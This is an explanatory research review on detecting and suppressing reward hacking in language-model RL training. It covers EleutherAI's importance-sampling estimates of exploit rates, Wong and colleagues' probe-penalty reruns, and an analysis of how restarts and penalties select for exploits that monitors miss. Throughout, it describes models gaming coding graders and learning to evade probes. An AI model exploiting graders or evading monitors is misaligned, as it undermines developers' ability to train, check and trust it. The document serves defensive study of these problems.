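An earlier warning would reduce the number of training steps lost. EleutherAI tried to estimate how likely a model is to exploit a task while the exploit is still too rare to sample directly. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then had the copy write reasoning, which tends to lead to exploits. The original model continued from the opening words of that reasoning, and EleutherAI counted how often an exploit followed.

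Since the original model would rarely begin that way, importance sampling gives each exploit a weight of p(y)/q(y), where p is the original model's probability of writing the opening y and q is the donor's. If the donor is 1,000 times as likely to write an opening, an exploit that follows it counts as one thousandth of an exploit. The average of these weights estimates the original model's exploit rate.

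EleutherAI tested this on GPT-OSS-20b, a model that learned to exploit coding problems. The table compares the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 100,000. An underestimate is dangerous for a rollback. A run of 102,400 rollouts would probably contain no exploits at the estimated rate, but about 30 at the measured rate. The estimates at later checkpoints are closer, although one is 140%, which is impossible.

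The slope of the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used it to predict which exploit types would eventually exceed 10% of answers. The AUC was 0.90 with data from the first two checkpoints and 1.00 with the first three. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than the donor, wrote the openings, the AUC was 0.27 and 0.52 respectively, no better than guessing.

The perfect score covers only 16 cases, six in which the exploit emerged and ten in which it did not. Eight of those ten came from models that EleutherAI had trained on other data, so the task was mostly to distinguish these models from one trained on exploits. EleutherAI acknowledges that this was too easy. It also trained the model by fine-tuning on examples of exploits, not by reinforcement learning, and the problems contained hints on how to carry out each exploit.

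The estimates are low because early exploits seem to be accidents that the model later learns to produce on purpose, while the donor's openings lead to deliberate exploits. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", but by checkpoint 44 this share had fallen to 16.7%. The method also needs examples of exploits to train the donor, so it cannot warn of kinds of exploit that nobody has thought of.

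In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) look for a precursor to reward hacking in what a model learns during reinforcement learning before the hacking becomes visible. One candidate is the ability to predict whether the grader will accept an answer. If that ability reliably grows before hacking starts, a developer could track it without knowing what the exploit is.

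### Repeating failed runs with a better probe

No controlled experiment appears to have compared rollback with penalties or screening. In the closest test, Wong and colleagues let three unmonitored runs fail, learned from them, and repeated them from the beginning.

They had the final model from each of the three runs write five answers to each of 704 held-out problems. They trained a probe on these answers, plus answers from the untrained model, to separate exploits from the rest. It caught 92% of exploits in held-out answers, compared with 51% for the standard probe. They then reran training with this probe as a penalty, using the same three seeds and seven new ones. A seed fixes the order of the data and the random numbers.

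| Seeds | Hacking | Average representation drift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The three that produced the probe's data | No breakouts | 0.0 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| Seven new ones | Suppressed | −0.32 (−0.36 to −0.27) |

Hacking stayed suppressed on the new seeds too, so the probe prevented it even without the old data order. Only the drift, the change in the probe's scores on unchanged text, depended on the seeds. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe has to match a run very closely to prevent evasion completely. It's unclear why the order of the data should matter this much, since all ten runs used the same problems and the penalty would soon have made even the repeated runs diverge from the originals. With only three repeated runs, the explanation remains uncertain.

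The experiment also cannot show what the fresh start contributed, because every repeated run had a better probe as well. The runs used the medium problem set, which the model initially solves 38% of the time, because some of the probe data overlapped with other sets. Using the medium set probably made hacking easier to suppress.

Wong and colleagues consider the method likely too expensive for most production training, since the developer has to let whole runs fail and then repeat them. A rollback would cost less. In the worked example, the developer could train a probe on the 5,120 rollouts, many of them exploits, from the 20 steps between onset and detection, then resume from step 50. Nobody has tested whether a probe built from such early exploits would work as well as one built from 400-step models.

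### How much a restart selects for hidden exploits

Restarting a run based on a detector's verdicts puts much less pressure on the detector than using those verdicts as a penalty. Choosing one of k runs supplies at most log₂(k) bits of information, or three bits for eight runs. By contrast, a penalty can use up to 102,400 verdicts in a 400-step run, each supplying at most one bit.

Each of these bits can at most double the risk of ending with exploits that the detector misses. If a single run has a 0.1% chance of ending that way, the chance that at least one of eight runs does is at most 0.8%. Even a developer who always picked the worst run would therefore raise the risk at most eightfold, which is three doublings. A penalty has no such low limit, because it can reinforce small steps towards evasion thousands of times within one run.

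The figure of 102,400 overstates the difference somewhat. If the monitor flags 10% of rollouts, each verdict carries only about 0.47 bits on average, or about 48,000 bits over the run, and the noisy updates pass on only part of that. The gap is still enormous, but only if the developer keeps the detector out of the reward after the restart. Training a probe on the failed run and then using it as a penalty, as Wong and colleagues did, brings back the stronger pressure.

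Even a few bits can matter if hidden hacking is not rare to begin with. Suppose 90% of attempts end in hacking that the detector catches, 8% end honestly, and 2% end in hacking that it misses. If a developer restarts until the detector finds nothing, one in five accepted runs will contain hidden hacking. This takes ten attempts on average and raises the risk of ending with hidden hacking from 2%, for a single attempt, to 20%.

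Repairing the loophole before restarting helps by making honest runs more common. If 93% of attempts then end honestly, 5% in visible hacking and 2% in hidden hacking, only about 2% of accepted runs contain hidden hacking. However, the repairs also select slightly for exploits that the monitor misses, because those keep earning reward, as Baker and colleagues warn. A rollback undoes what the model has learned from those exploits since the checkpoint, but the model can find them again if the bugs remain.
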